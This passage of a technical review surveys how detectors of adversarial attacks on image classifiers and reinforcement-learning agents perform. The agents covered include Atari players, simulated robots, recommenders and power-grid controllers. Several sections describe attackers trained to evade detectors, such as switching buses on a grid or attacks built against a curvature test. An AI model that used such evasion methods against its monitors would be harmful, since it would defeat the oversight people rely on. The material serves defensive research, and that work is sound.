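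Wang and colleagues argue that the noise distributions of all attacks with the same size limit lie close together, so a large enough set of altered distributions should cover them all. This argument relies on treating adversarial noise as normally distributed within fixed limits. It also doesn't prove that a detector trained on finitely many samples will recognise everything in the covered region, and the researchers themselves call the method heuristic.

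The test results are nonetheless strong. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the AUROC was between 0.986 and 0.994 on eight unseen attacks that use gradients, and between 0.92 and 0.99 on five attacks that use generative models, which make the altered image look more natural. In a separate test on CIFAR10, replacing FGSM with other starting attacks still gave an AUROC above 0.99.

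The transfer to most of these attacks depends on the step that confines the mask's noise to edges. Without that step, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.72 on four generative attacks, though it stayed at 0.99 on a fifth, CDA, which spreads its changes over the whole image. The detector had no samples of these attacks, but Wang and colleagues had noticed that generative attacks concentrate their changes in detailed and prominent areas, and they designed the mask to imitate this. The results therefore support training on a broad family of forgeries, provided it includes changes like those the attacks make, which the designers knew in this case.

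EPSAD, one of the detectors they compared with theirs, had an AUROC of 0.9998 on the basic iterative method but 0.15 on Diff-PGD. EPSAD checks images using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. Diff-PGD also uses a diffusion model, to make its adversarial images realistic, which may be why EPSAD scored most of them as more normal than real photographs.

### Detectors that watch an agent or its opponent

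Transfer also occurs in reinforcement learning, at least between attacks that change an agent's behaviour in similar ways. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Recommender Systems*, studied an agent that recommends Amazon products by following a path through a graph of users, products and their features. The attacks alter the numbers that represent the agent's state. The detector uses only the path the agent takes, which its designers hoped would avoid the need to model each attack's effect on the inputs.

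The detector was trained on one form of FGSM and tested on six attacks. The paper describes the training attack as an L∞ version in one place and an L₁ version in another, but the two had almost identical effects on the agent's paths. The table below shows the results for beauty products. Its last column gives the maximum mean discrepancy between normal and attacked paths, which was 0.12 between two samples of normal paths.

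| Attack | Share of attacked paths caught | Distance from normal paths |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L₁ | 89% | 0.60 |
| FGSM, L∞ | 87% | 0.57 |
| Jacobian-based saliency map | 79% | 0.41 |
| DeepFool | 84% | 0.18 |
| Counterfactual, which swaps parts of two states | 90% | 0.23 |
| FGSM, L₂ | 12% | 0.02 |

The published precision figures imply that the detector also raised an alarm on about 8% of normal paths, so it barely detected the L₂ attack. That attack left the agent's paths almost unchanged, and a detector that reads actions can't detect an attack that doesn't alter them. Such an attack will often do little harm, but this one lowered a standard measure of recommendation quality by 16%.

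Similarity between attacks doesn't fully explain which unseen attacks a detector catches. The detector caught most of DeepFool's paths even though they were far from those of L₁ FGSM, with a discrepancy of 0.46. Two attacks can differ greatly overall and still share the one feature that a detector uses.

Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023), in *Know Your Enemy*, studied opponents that attack by behaving strangely, without altering any observation. In a simulated penalty shoot-out, a goalkeeper trained to exploit the kicker's weaknesses may writhe on the ground and still win, because the sight confuses the kicker. The researchers trained classifiers to tell such goalkeepers from ordinary ones using only what the kicker observes. The best of several standard methods was about 71% accurate from a single step. A recurrent network, which reads the steps in order, reached about 98% on whole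 episodes.

During play, the detector averaged the network's last 35 outputs and could answer "unsure". It correctly identified adversarial goalkeepers 90.4% of the time and was unsure the rest of the time. The kicker's average win rate rose from 55.3% to 72.1% when it responded to an alarm by ignoring the goalkeeper's movements.

These results show that a few dozen steps can reveal what a single step does not. Caulfield Curley and colleagues report no test on attackers left out of training, so the classifier may have learned only that these particular goalkeepers lie down, and it might not recognise a new kind of adversarial opponent. They suggest penalising an attacker during training whenever its behaviour can be distinguished from ordinary play, which would produce a much harder test.

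### Attackers who train against the detector

*Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (Aslami, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test of this kind on a simulated power grid. The grid has ten buses, the junctions where power lines meet. Smart inverters, which connect sources such as solar panels to the grid, help keep its frequency steady. The attacker tries to make the frequency swing by changing the control setting of one inverter at a time. This changes the true state of the grid, so it is not an observation attack either, but the detector again faces an attacker who chooses where and when to act.

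A recurrent network that needs no attack data predicts the state the grid should be in. Every six steps, a classifier trained on attacks compares this prediction with the actual state and either identifies which of 10 buses was attacked or reports no attack. Accuracy is the share of these checks that the classifier gets right. Identifying the wrong bus counts as an error, so the classifier may still detect some attacks when its accuracy is low.

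The original detector trained on synthetic attacks that each hit a single bus at random moments throughout an episode. It was 71.6% accurate on new attacks of this type. Aslami and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, rewarding it for disturbing the frequency and penalizing it whenever the detector identified the attacked bus. The attacker learned to switch between buses. The detector was right only until the first switch, and its accuracy fell to 3.61%, below the 9% expected from random guessing.

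Retraining the detector on this attacker raised its accuracy on that attacker to 56.62% but lowered its accuracy on the synthetic attacks to 23.6%, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The retrained detector started with the original's weights, but it was then trained only on the new attacker. Nothing in that training penalised it for getting worse at detecting the old attacks, so it ended up handling them as if it had never seen them. An attacker could exploit this by going back to an old method.

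Aslami and colleagues repeated the cycle three more times. After the last round, accuracy on the synthetic attacks was 13.6%. On average, accuracy on an earlier attack fell by a factor of 1.7 after one further round of retraining and by a factor of 3.1 after three.

Training on all the attackers together prevented the forgetting. The resulting detector was 75.4% accurate on the synthetic attacks and at least 98.8% accurate on each of the four learned attackers. Aslami and colleagues caution that those attackers varied little, which meant that much of the test data had already appeared in training. They also trained a fifth attacker against the original detector and its four retrained versions. The jointly trained detector was only 21.7% accurate on this new attacker, even though the attacker had never trained against it.

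The individual figures are imprecise. An episode has 500 steps and therefore 83 checks, and most results for learned attackers are consistent with a single episode. For example, 3.61% is 3 correct answers out of 83, and 21.7% is 18. All episodes also started from the same condition. The drops in accuracy are too large to be due to chance, but small differences between detectors mean little.

Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection*, trained an attacker and a detector together on the same model grid. In five runs, the detector was 63% to 77% accurate on the attacker it had trained with. A detector trained only on synthetic attacks was 36% to 61% accurate on the same attackers, which had not trained against it. This is far above the 3.61% in the study by Aslami and colleagues, which suggests that much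 of the collapse in that study came from the attacker adapting to the detector. The comparison is rough because the two training procedures differed.

The detector that Chen and colleagues trained alongside an attacker did worse than the one trained on synthetic data against simple attacks that hit one bus continuously. The only exception was bus 6, which the attacker had often targeted during training. Starting from the synthetic-data detector's weights largely fixed this, although the same step had failed for Aslami and colleagues. One possible reason is that their detector trained against a fixed attacker, while this one faced an attacker that kept changing. Even then, the detector was only 33% to 46% accurate against the new attacker it trained with, which had learned to cause less damage and be harder to locate. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker trained this way can't be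 expected to find every possible attack.

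## Why is the attack distribution often unknown in reinforcement learning?

What happens in an attacked episode depends on the attacker, the agent's policy and the environment. A defender usually has the policy and can study the environment, but the attacker decides which observations to falsify and how, often after studying the policy and sometimes the detector too.

### The probability of an attacked episode

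Franzmeyer and colleagues write the probability of an attacked episode as a product. Let hₜ stand for everything the agent has observed and done before step t. For an agent that acts only on its current observation, the product is

p(s₀) ν(o₀ | s₀) π(a₀ | o₀) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ν(oₜ | sₜ, hₜ) π(aₜ | oₜ), for t = 1 to T.

The p terms describe the environment, the π terms describe the agent, and the ν terms describe the attacker. Without an attack, oₜ always equals sₜ and the attacker terms drop out.

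A detector receives the observations and actions but not the true states, so its attack distribution is the sum of this product over all possible sequences of true states. Dividing that sum by the probability of the same record in normal operation gives the likelihood ratio that the best test needs:

Σₛ [p(s₀) ν(o₀ | s₀) ∏ₜ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ν(oₜ | sₜ, hₜ)] / [p(o₀) ∏ₜ p(oₜ | oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)].

The policy terms appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. A defender with an accurate model of the environment could compute this ratio without any attacked episodes if they knew ν, but they don't know it.

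The policy still matters, because attackers usually choose their false observations to suit it. Suppose the car from earlier is 1 metre from the wall, and the attacker reports the smallest distance that will stop the car from braking. If the policy brakes whenever the wall seems closer than 4 metres, the attacker adds just over 3 metres. If an updated policy brakes only below 2 metres, the same attacker adds just over 1 metre. A detector tuned on attacks against the old policy might raise an alarm only when the added distance is at least 1.5 metres, and would then miss the attack on the new policy.

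The environment affects the attacker's choice too. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* treats the attacker as a second agent whose actions are false observations and whose reward is the negative of the victim's. If this attacker shows the victim o in state s, the next state has probability

p̂(s′ | s, o) = Σₐ π(a | o) p(s′ | s, a).

Both π and p appear in this formula, so a change to either can change the attacker's best rule. On an icy road, for example, briefly hiding the wall may be enough to cause a crash, while on a dry road the attacker would need several false readings.

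In the same paper's tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which of two attacks did more damage depended on how the agent had been trained. An ordinary agent scored 3,167 without an attack, 2,101 under random noise and 1,464 under the critic attack, which uses an estimate of how good each action is. An agent trained with the robustness penalty of Zhang and colleagues scored 3,705 without an attack and 3,789 under the critic attack, but only 2,710 under random noise. An attacker choosing between the two would therefore use the critic attack on the first agent and random noise on the second.

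Some attacks carry over from one policy to another, as the black-box attacks of Huang and colleagues did. Old attack samples may therefore still be useful after a policy update, but the defender can't tell how useful without attacking the new policy.

### Method and target

A threat model that limits the size of the alteration does not specify the attacker's method. The table gives average scores from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* for ordinary agents controlling two simulated robots, under attacks that all had the same L∞ limit of 0.15.

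| Attack | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Critic | 4,934 | 5,761 |
| Snooping, a black-box attack | 3,668 | 1,637 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa, which learns its own value estimate | 268 | 489 |
| Learned attacker | −872 | −660 |

Robust Sarsa made the robots stop moving, while the learned attacker made them run backwards. Someone designing a detector who knew only the limit of 0.15 would have to prepare for all of these behaviours.

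New attack methods also keep appearing. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took agents that drive simulated cars and trained them further against PGD. They then attacked the agents with a variant that shifts the agent's whole distribution of actions, whereas PGD works from a single sampled action. In a task that involves driving to buttons, the retrained agent scored 9.3 under PGD and 7.5 under the new method with the same number of iterations. The drops in two other tasks were proportionally smaller.

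The attacker's goal adds uncertainty too. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that lures game-playing agents to particular states. The attack uses a model that predicts future frames to find a series of actions ending near the target. It then computes a false frame that makes the agent take the first of these actions, and plans again from the new state. In three of five Atari games, it brought agents to randomly generated targets within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. It did worse in the other two, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate. Each target requires its own series of false frames and takes the agent through different states, so recordings of attacks with one target may be of little help in detecting attacks with another.

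### Timing

An attacker can also decide at every step whether to act or wait. Lin and colleagues point out that this gives 2ᴸ possible schedules for an episode of L steps. Even an attacker who alters only 10 of an episode's 200 steps has about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ schedules to choose from.

Most of these schedules would achieve little. In Pong, a false frame can make the agent miss when the ball is close to the paddle but has no effect when the ball is far away. Lin and colleagues therefore attack only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another, which they measure by

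c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s).

The attacker alters a frame only when c(s) reaches a threshold β. Across five games, this did as much damage as attacking every frame while altering only about 25% of them. A defender can also compute c(s), and so could predict when this attacker would attack, but would have to guess both that the attacker uses this rule and the value of β.

Knowing which steps will be attacked can greatly improve detection, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that the score at each unattacked step independently follows N(0,1), and that altering a step adds 1 to its score. A designer who expects attacks on every step averages the score over all 200 steps in an episode. With false alarms in 1% of episodes, this detector catches almost every attack that alters all 200 steps, but only about 5% of attacks that alter ten. A designer who knew which ten steps would be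 altered could average over only those steps and catch about 80% at the same false alarm rate.

### Attackers that plan and adapt

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call an attacker myopic if it only tries to spoil the agent's current action. A stronger attacker may let the agent act sensibly for a while if this leads the agent towards a trap. In a small grid world in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the attacker repeatedly led the agent into a trap, even though it could shift the agent's reported position by only one cell. The agent looked up its actions in a table rather than using a neural network, and the attack worked because the policy relied on knowing the agent's exact position.

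Researchers train such attackers by reinforcement learning, which is difficult when each false observation is a whole image. Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, has one part that learns which way to push the agent's action probabilities and another that computes a false observation to push them that way. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the first part has far less to learn than an attacker that must choose every pixel.

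An attacker that plans ahead is hard to predict because a false observation may serve a purpose that becomes clear only many steps later. Two attackers trained for the same goal can also learn different policies if their settings differ.

Attackers may also respond to the defence. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that a defender can practise against any attacker but can't be certain which one will appear after deployment. Because ν depends on hₜ, the attacker can use everything the detector has already received, and some do so to keep the observed episodes statistically normal. Installing a detector can therefore change the distribution it was built to recognise, as happened on the simulated power grid.

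### How one false observation affects later ones

Suppose an attacker alters only the observation at step t. From the next step on, the agent receives true observations, and every remaining term in the product is the same as in normal operation. But the agent has acted on false information, so sₜ₊₁ may be a state it almost never reaches otherwise.

Pong is an extreme example of how altering one frame can change the frames that follow. In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024), six of the seven kinds of agent tested averaged the maximum score of 21 without an attack, which means they won every game 21–0. If one false frame makes such an agent miss the ball, its opponent scores a point. If the image includes the scoreboard, every later frame of that game will show an opponent's score that never appears in the agent's normal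 data.

This makes attacked episodes difficult to label. If the designer labels only the altered frame as an attack, the detector learns that the strange frames after it are normal, but labelling all of those frames as attacks too trains it to recognise an agent in trouble. A detector trained the second way may work well in tests, but it will also raise an alarm when a car skids on ice without any attacker. It may also detect an attack only after the agent has missed the ball or come too close to the wall. A detector that checks whether each observation follows from the previous one would not flag the later frames, so it would have to catch the altered frame or the return to true observations.

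### Why attacked episodes are hard to collect

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on an Anki Vector, a small robot that steers by camera. The attack used a printed pattern designed to make the robot choose a bad action, which could lead to a collision. It had to work despite camera noise, the limited range of colours a printer can produce, and imprecise placement. The pattern was tested at five positions around the robot's field of view and from 50 viewing angles. When the attacker had full access to the robot's network, the attack succeeded 55% of the time with the pattern straight ahead and 33% of the time with it to the left. A black-box version succeeded 50% and 29% of the time in those positions.

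These figures describe one policy on one toy robot, whose collisions do little damage. Repeating the tests with a car or an industrial arm would put people and equipment at risk. Estimating a true positive rate of around 90% to within five percentage points also takes about 140 independent attacked episodes, and a defender would need a new set for each attacker and each major policy update.

Simulation removes the danger, but a simulator reproduces the real machine imperfectly. Agents often do worse in the real world than in the simulator they trained in, which Schott and colleagues describe as the reality gap. Simulated attacks face the same problem, since a pattern that works on a clean simulated image may fail once it is printed and photographed.

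A simulated attacker also has only the abilities its designer gave it. It can discover behaviour nobody planned, such as making a robot run backwards, but it can't use a sensor or a form of interference that the simulator leaves out. Pan and colleagues also attacked simulated robots by changing properties such as body mass by up to 10%, without altering the robots' observations. A defender who had simulated only false observations would have no examples of this attack.

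### What a defender may know

Some limits on what an attacker can do are easy to establish. For example, an attacker who can interfere with satellite signals may have no access to a car's wheel sensors, and one who has to print a pattern can use only printable colours.

Limits on the attacker's computing time can further narrow the range of possible attacks. One black-box method that Pan and colleagues tested queries the agent twice for each pixel, or 14,112 times for an image of 84 by 84 pixels. They classify it as too slow to use on every frame. A faster version computes a pattern from the first few frames and adds it to all later ones. In a driving simulator, a pattern computed from ten frames cut the agent's score from 571 to 9. A defender who knows that the attacker has little time and can only query the agent might reasonably expect a pattern that stays the same from frame to frame.

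Such limits do not determine ν, but if they are correct, they can support a worst-case guarantee like that of the two-sided detector for the car.

### Training against a learned attacker

A defender with a simulator can also train an attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* introduces a method for this called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The attacker first learns to lower the return of a fixed agent, then the agent learns to do well against the fixed attacker, and the two steps repeat. The attacker can learn to lower the agent's return just by running the agent, without access to its network.

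The best ATLA agent for Ant scored 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under the most damaging of hundreds of attackers, compared with −872 for an ordinary agent. Training against a weaker attack, the critic attack, did not give this protection. Agents trained that way fell to −672 on Ant and 291 on Hopper, below the 636 that an agent with no defence scored on Hopper.

ATLA is meant to train a robust agent, but it could also produce data for a detector. The defender would freeze the final agent and attacker, run episodes with and without the attacker, and label them accordingly. This would provide as many attacked episodes as needed, all generated by one attacker's rule.

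If an agent is trained against the most damaging attacker, and that attacker really is optimal, no other permitted attacker can push the agent's return lower. A detector trained on the same attacker has no such guarantee, because the most damaging attack need not be the hardest to detect. The detector may catch it but miss a milder attack that still causes a crash. In practice, a learned attacker may not be optimal either, and training the power-grid detector on several learned attackers did not prepare it for a new one.

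Alternating training also takes twice as many interactions with the environment, because the agent and the attacker each need their own (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*). The attacker learns from the current agent's episodes, but the agent then changes, so old episodes can't simply be reused. Belaire and colleagues report that one version of ATLA, which uses PA-AD as its attacker, needed 2 million steps for HalfCheetah. This would take about 28 hours on a physical robot that acts 20 times a second.

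Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training a separate attacker by using the agent's own estimates of future return to identify which false observations would hurt it most. This works because the attacker's gain is the agent's loss. The method requires fewer interactions with the environment, but the defender must still limit the size of the perturbations and decide how strongly the simulated attacker favours the most harmful observations.

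### Avoiding a commitment to one attacker

Belaire and colleagues train agents without running any particular attacker in the environment. Their agents try to keep their return high while reducing the adversarial counterfactual error, which is the difference between the return expected without an attack and the return expected with one. Computing this error exactly would require knowing what the true state might be behind each observation. They estimate it by assuming that the true state s lies within a distance ε of the observation o, and that attackers prefer alterations that change the agent's behaviour. In the simpler of their two methods, A2B, the weight of each possible true state is proportional to

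exp(D_KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | o))),

where D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ between s and o. Suppose the car's reading is 3 metres and ε is 2 metres. If the policy would act very differently at 1 metre, with a divergence of 2, but exactly the same at 4 metres, then 1 metre gets about seven times as much weight as 4 metres.

The other method, A3B, assumes more about the attacker. For each possible true state, it uses a 50-step PGD attack to estimate the most disruptive observation an attacker could have produced. It gives little weight to a state if the attacker could have done much more damage from that state than the actual observation does.

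The table shows average scores under PA-AD attackers trained against the finished agents. Protected, an earlier method, prepares several policies and can spend 800 complete episodes under attack learning which to use.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −388 | 427 | 167 | −121 |
| A2B | 4,393 | 3,997 | 2,441 | 2,821 |
| A3B | 4,478 | 4,931 | 2,580 | 3,205 |
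| Protected, without adaptation | 2,331 | 4,480 | 2,210 | 3,103 |
| Protected, with adaptation | 4,411 | 5,803 | 2,896 | 4,312 |

A2B and A3B did far better than the ordinary agents, though neither had trained against PA-AD. A3B beat A2B on all four robots, which suggests the extra assumption about the attacker helped even though PA-AD is not a PGD attack. Protected did best on three robots once it had adapted to the attacker it faced, so data on the actual attacker still helped. But Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't wait until after a catastrophe to adapt.

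These methods make an agent more robust without raising an alarm, but a detector could use the same approach. Wu and colleagues describe a detector for robot path planning that goes further by learning only from normal planning data. A2B and A3B still assume that an attack will change the agent's action probabilities, and their estimates of the true state would be poor if an attacker could cause a crash by changing the agent's actions only slightly.

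## Can the policy's own response reveal an unknown attack?

An attacker usually computes a false observation by searching for one that makes the policy choose badly. The policy may behave differently around an observation found this way than around a normal one. A defender can check by altering the observation slightly and measuring how the action probabilities change. This requires access to the policy and a recording of normal operation, but no attack samples. In tests on Atari games, the best version of this method caught most attacks of six kinds, but it did worse against attackers who knew about it. The tests did not include attacks that apply the same alteration to every observation.

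### Probing with random noise

*The Odds are Odd* used this idea to protect image classifiers. A classifier computes a score f for each class and picks the class with the highest. Suppose it assigns an image x to class y. The test adds random noise η and measures how much the noise helps another class z:

g(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].

It averages this over many noise samples, standardises the result using normal images, and raises an alarm if any class z gains more than its threshold. The reasoning is that an attack finds a narrow region where the classifier is wrong, surrounded by images it would still assign to the original class. Noise therefore tends to push an attacked image back towards that class, but moves a normal image in no particular direction.

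On CIFAR10, the odds-ratio test caught 95.0% of PGD examples with 0.8% false positives, and 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner examples with 4.8% false positives. *The Odds are Odd* describes the test as independent of the attack, but says that it was calibrated on perturbations with an L∞ limit and that calibrating on L₂ perturbations would probably improve the Carlini-Wagner result. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) repeats an earlier criticism that the test relies on the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

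Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, apply the idea to agents. They define the loss of a state s, relative to a target distribution τ over actions, as

J(s, τ) = −Σₐ τ(a) log π(a | s).

Here s is whatever the agent receives, whether true or false. The detector assigns all of τ's weight to the policy's most probable action at s, so J is the negative natural logarithm of that action's probability under the policy. J is 0.11 when this probability is 0.9, and 0.69 when it is 0.5.

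Their simpler detector, the first-order test, adds random noise η and computes

K(s, η) = J(s + η, τ) − J(s, τ),

with τ fixed at the action preferred before the noise. If J were a straight slope around s, the noise would raise it as often as lower it, and K would average zero at attacked and unattacked states alike. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that the averages differed, so J must bend. Averaging over noise cancels the effect of the slope but leaves the effect of the curvature.

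### Measuring the curvature

The second-order test subtracts the slope directly. It compares the loss after a small step η with the loss that the gradient at s predicts:

L(s, η) = J(s + η) − J(s) − ∇J(s)·η.

For small steps on a smooth function, this is approximately ½ηᵀHη, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the observation. L is negative if the loss curves downwards along η and positive if it curves upwards.

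The most direct measure of downward curvature would be the smallest eigenvalue of H, which gives the curvature in the direction where J bends down most. But an Atari agent typically receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so H would have nearly 800 million entries. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen therefore measure the curvature in a single direction:

η = ε·sign(∇J)/‖∇J‖₂.

This is the direction of an FGSM step, so the probe amounts to a small attack on the observation the agent has just received.

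1. Run the agent without an attack, compute L at every state it visits, and record the mean L̄ and the standard deviation σ.
2. Choose t so that an acceptable share of these states, such as 1%, lies more than t standard deviations from the mean.
3. During operation, compute L for each observation and raise an alarm if |L − L̄| > tσ.

Each check needs one gradient and two evaluations of the policy. As an invented example, suppose that J is 0.10 at some observation and the gradient predicts 0.20 after the step. At an ordinary state the loss might rise only to 0.17, which gives L = −0.03. At an attacked state it might rise to 0.24, which gives L = 0.04. If L has a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.02 in normal operation, the attacked state is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of t = 3 would flag it.

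Dividing by the length of the gradient makes the step longer where the gradient is small. On a smooth function, L is then roughly proportional to the curvature divided by the square of the gradient's length. Attacked and ordinary states with the same curvature could therefore have different scores because their gradients differ in size.

### Why an attack might change the curvature

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen model the attacker as someone who wants the agent to follow a target distribution τ while keeping the false observation close to the true state s₀. The attacker minimises

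f(s) = J(s, τ) + D(s),

where D is a convex function that measures the distance from s₀. One example is D(s) = (c/2)‖s − s₀‖², whose curvature is c in every direction.

Their proposition says that if the attacked observation s* is a local minimum of f, and the curvature of D is at most c in every direction, then the smallest eigenvalue of J's Hessian at s* is at least −c. To prove it, let v be the direction, of length 1, that belongs to this smallest eigenvalue λ. At a local minimum, f can't curve downwards in any direction, so

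0 ≤ vᵀ(H_J + H_D)v = λ + vᵀH_D v ≤ λ + c,

where H_J and H_D are the Hessians of J and D. Rearranging gives λ ≥ −c. In plain terms, if J bent down more sharply than the distance term bends up, the attacker could improve the attack by moving a little further, so the search would not have stopped there.

This argument doesn't apply to ordinary states. Training adjusts the network's weights to work well across all the states the agent visits, but it doesn't move individual states to low points of the loss. The loss at an ordinary state may therefore curve downwards much more sharply than −c. The proposition limits the curvature only at attacked states, so experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary states differ.

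The attacker's τ must also match the detector's. They match when the attacker targets a single action and succeeds, because the agent then prefers that action at the false observation. An attacker who only wants to make the original action less likely minimises a different function.

Another difficulty is that most Atari agents' networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that, for ReLU classifiers with the same kind of loss as J, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at almost every input. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives a similar proof. This happens because the network's outputs change linearly with its input until some unit switches on or off, and the loss curves upwards as a function of those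 outputs. The bound λ ≥ −c would then hold at almost every observation, attacked or not, so it could not separate attacked observations from normal ones.

Such a loss can still bend downwards where units switch. For example, a line that rises and then flattens has no curvature on either side of the corner, but a step across the corner gives a negative L. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen measured mostly negative scores at ordinary states. In a ReLU network, negative scores can only come from steps that cross such corners.

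The argument can be adapted to finite steps, which avoids the Hessian of J altogether. Suppose that f is no lower at s* + η than at s*, and that J has a gradient at s*. Then J(s* + η) − J(s*) is at least D(s*) − D(s* + η), and ∇J(s*) = −∇D(s*) because the gradient of f is zero at a minimum. Substituting both into the definition of L gives

L(s*, η) ≥ −[D(s* + η) − D(s*) − ∇D(s*)·η] ≥ −(c/2)‖η‖².

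This bound applies to ReLU networks, but only if s* is at least as good for the attacker as the point the probe reaches. It is not enough for s* to be better than the points immediately around it.

### Results on seven Atari games

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested both detectors and the odds-ratio test on RiverRaid, RoadRunner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. They set every detector to raise false alarms on 1% of unattacked states. The table gives the lowest and highest true positive rates across the seven games. Nesterov momentum is another iterative gradient method, and Elastic Net is a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that alters fewer pixels.

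| Attack | Second-order test | First-order test | Odds-ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4–100% | 41.3–99.0% | 26.4–91.1% |
| Momentum iterative method | 91.0–100% | 47.0–99.1% | 49.9–92.9% |
| Nesterov momentum | 86.5–100% | 57.4–99.7% | 51.7–92.5% |
| DeepFool | 86.0–99.6% | 26.8–93.6% | 23.4–61.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.3–98.8% | 11.9–78.5% | 0.4–11.8% |
| Elastic Net | 68.7–94.3% | 21.2–74.3% | 1.4–21.0% |

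The second-order test had the highest rate in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack. The first-order test did slightly better in the other two, Alien and Seaquest under Nesterov momentum. Attacked states generally had higher values of L than ordinary ones, as the theory predicts.

The odds-ratio test did far worse against Carlini-Wagner examples on game-playing agents than it had on CIFAR10. The stricter limit on false alarms, 1% instead of 4.8%, probably explains part of the drop. The change from photographs to game frames, and from classifiers to agents, may explain more.

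The proposition may help explain why Carlini-Wagner and Elastic Net were the hardest attacks for the second-order test to detect. Carlini-Wagner minimises the size of the change, so it gives the distance term more weight, which increases c and weakens the bound. Elastic Net also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. That penalty has a sharp corner at zero, so no finite c limits its curvature and the proposition doesn't apply. Elastic Net had the lowest detection rate of the six attacks in every game except Robotank.

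FGSM doesn't fit this explanation, because its single step generally doesn't end at a local minimum, yet it was the easiest attack to detect. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that attacks with a size limit implicitly solve a problem similar to the one in their model. Their argument is less convincing for a single step than for a long search, so the theory is better treated as a motivation for the score than as a full explanation of why it works.

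A false positive rate of 1% per state is also high for many uses. An agent that acts 15 times a second would raise a false alarm about every seven seconds on average, unless the defender combined evidence from several steps. The rate applies only to states like those in the recorded run.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen first tried a kind of attack that had already defeated the odds-ratio test on images. In six games, this attack cut the odds-ratio test's detection rate to between 0.6% and 1.6%, about the same as its false alarm rate. The second-order test still caught 86.3% to 98.8% of the altered states.

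They then designed an attack specifically against the second-order test. Its detection rate fell to between 38.1% in Seaquest and 84.9% in RoadRunner. The largest drop was in Alien, from 94.5% on ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples to 44.5% on the new ones. In Robotank the rate fell only from 71.3% to 65.7%. The first-order test caught 9.7% to 62.1% of examples from an attack designed against it.

The attacker in these tests had to give up some effectiveness to avoid detection, but Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only settings that reduced the attack's effect on the agent's performance by at most 10%. An attacker who accepted a larger reduction or had a better search method could probably evade the detector more often. These figures are therefore for one well-informed attacker, and the worst-case detection rate may be lower.

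### Earlier detectors

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen incorrectly claim to be the first to investigate the detection of adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning. Six years earlier, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) presented a detector for Atari agents that was also built without adversarial examples, in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*. Tekgul and Marchal published another detector, AD³, in 2021. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen cite neither paper. Schott and colleagues list the 2017 detector alongside Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's method in a survey of detection methods for agents.

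The narrower claim that they were the first to use the curvature of an agent's policy loss is more plausible, but researchers had already used curvature to detect attacks on image classifiers. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measured the average curvature of the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier changes its answer, near each image. The average was positive for 97% of original images in one network and 94% in another, and negative for 96% and 93% of attacked images, respectively.

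### Attacks computed without the current state

The second-order test needs no attack samples, but its theory assumes that the attacker searched for a false observation near the current state. Universal perturbations don't meet this assumption. Tekgul and Marchal optimise their perturbations for recorded states where the choice of action matters most, rather than for the state under attack. With such a pattern r, the attacked observation s + r will generally not be a local minimum of J plus the distance from s. In that case, neither the proposition nor its finite-step version bounds the score.

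The detector might still catch universal perturbations, as it caught FGSM. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) attributes them to directions in which the decision boundary curves the same way around many images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) found that the directions to which policies are most sensitive are correlated across Atari games. If many states share the same sensitive directions, a universal perturbation could resemble one found by searching at each state separately, and could affect L similarly.

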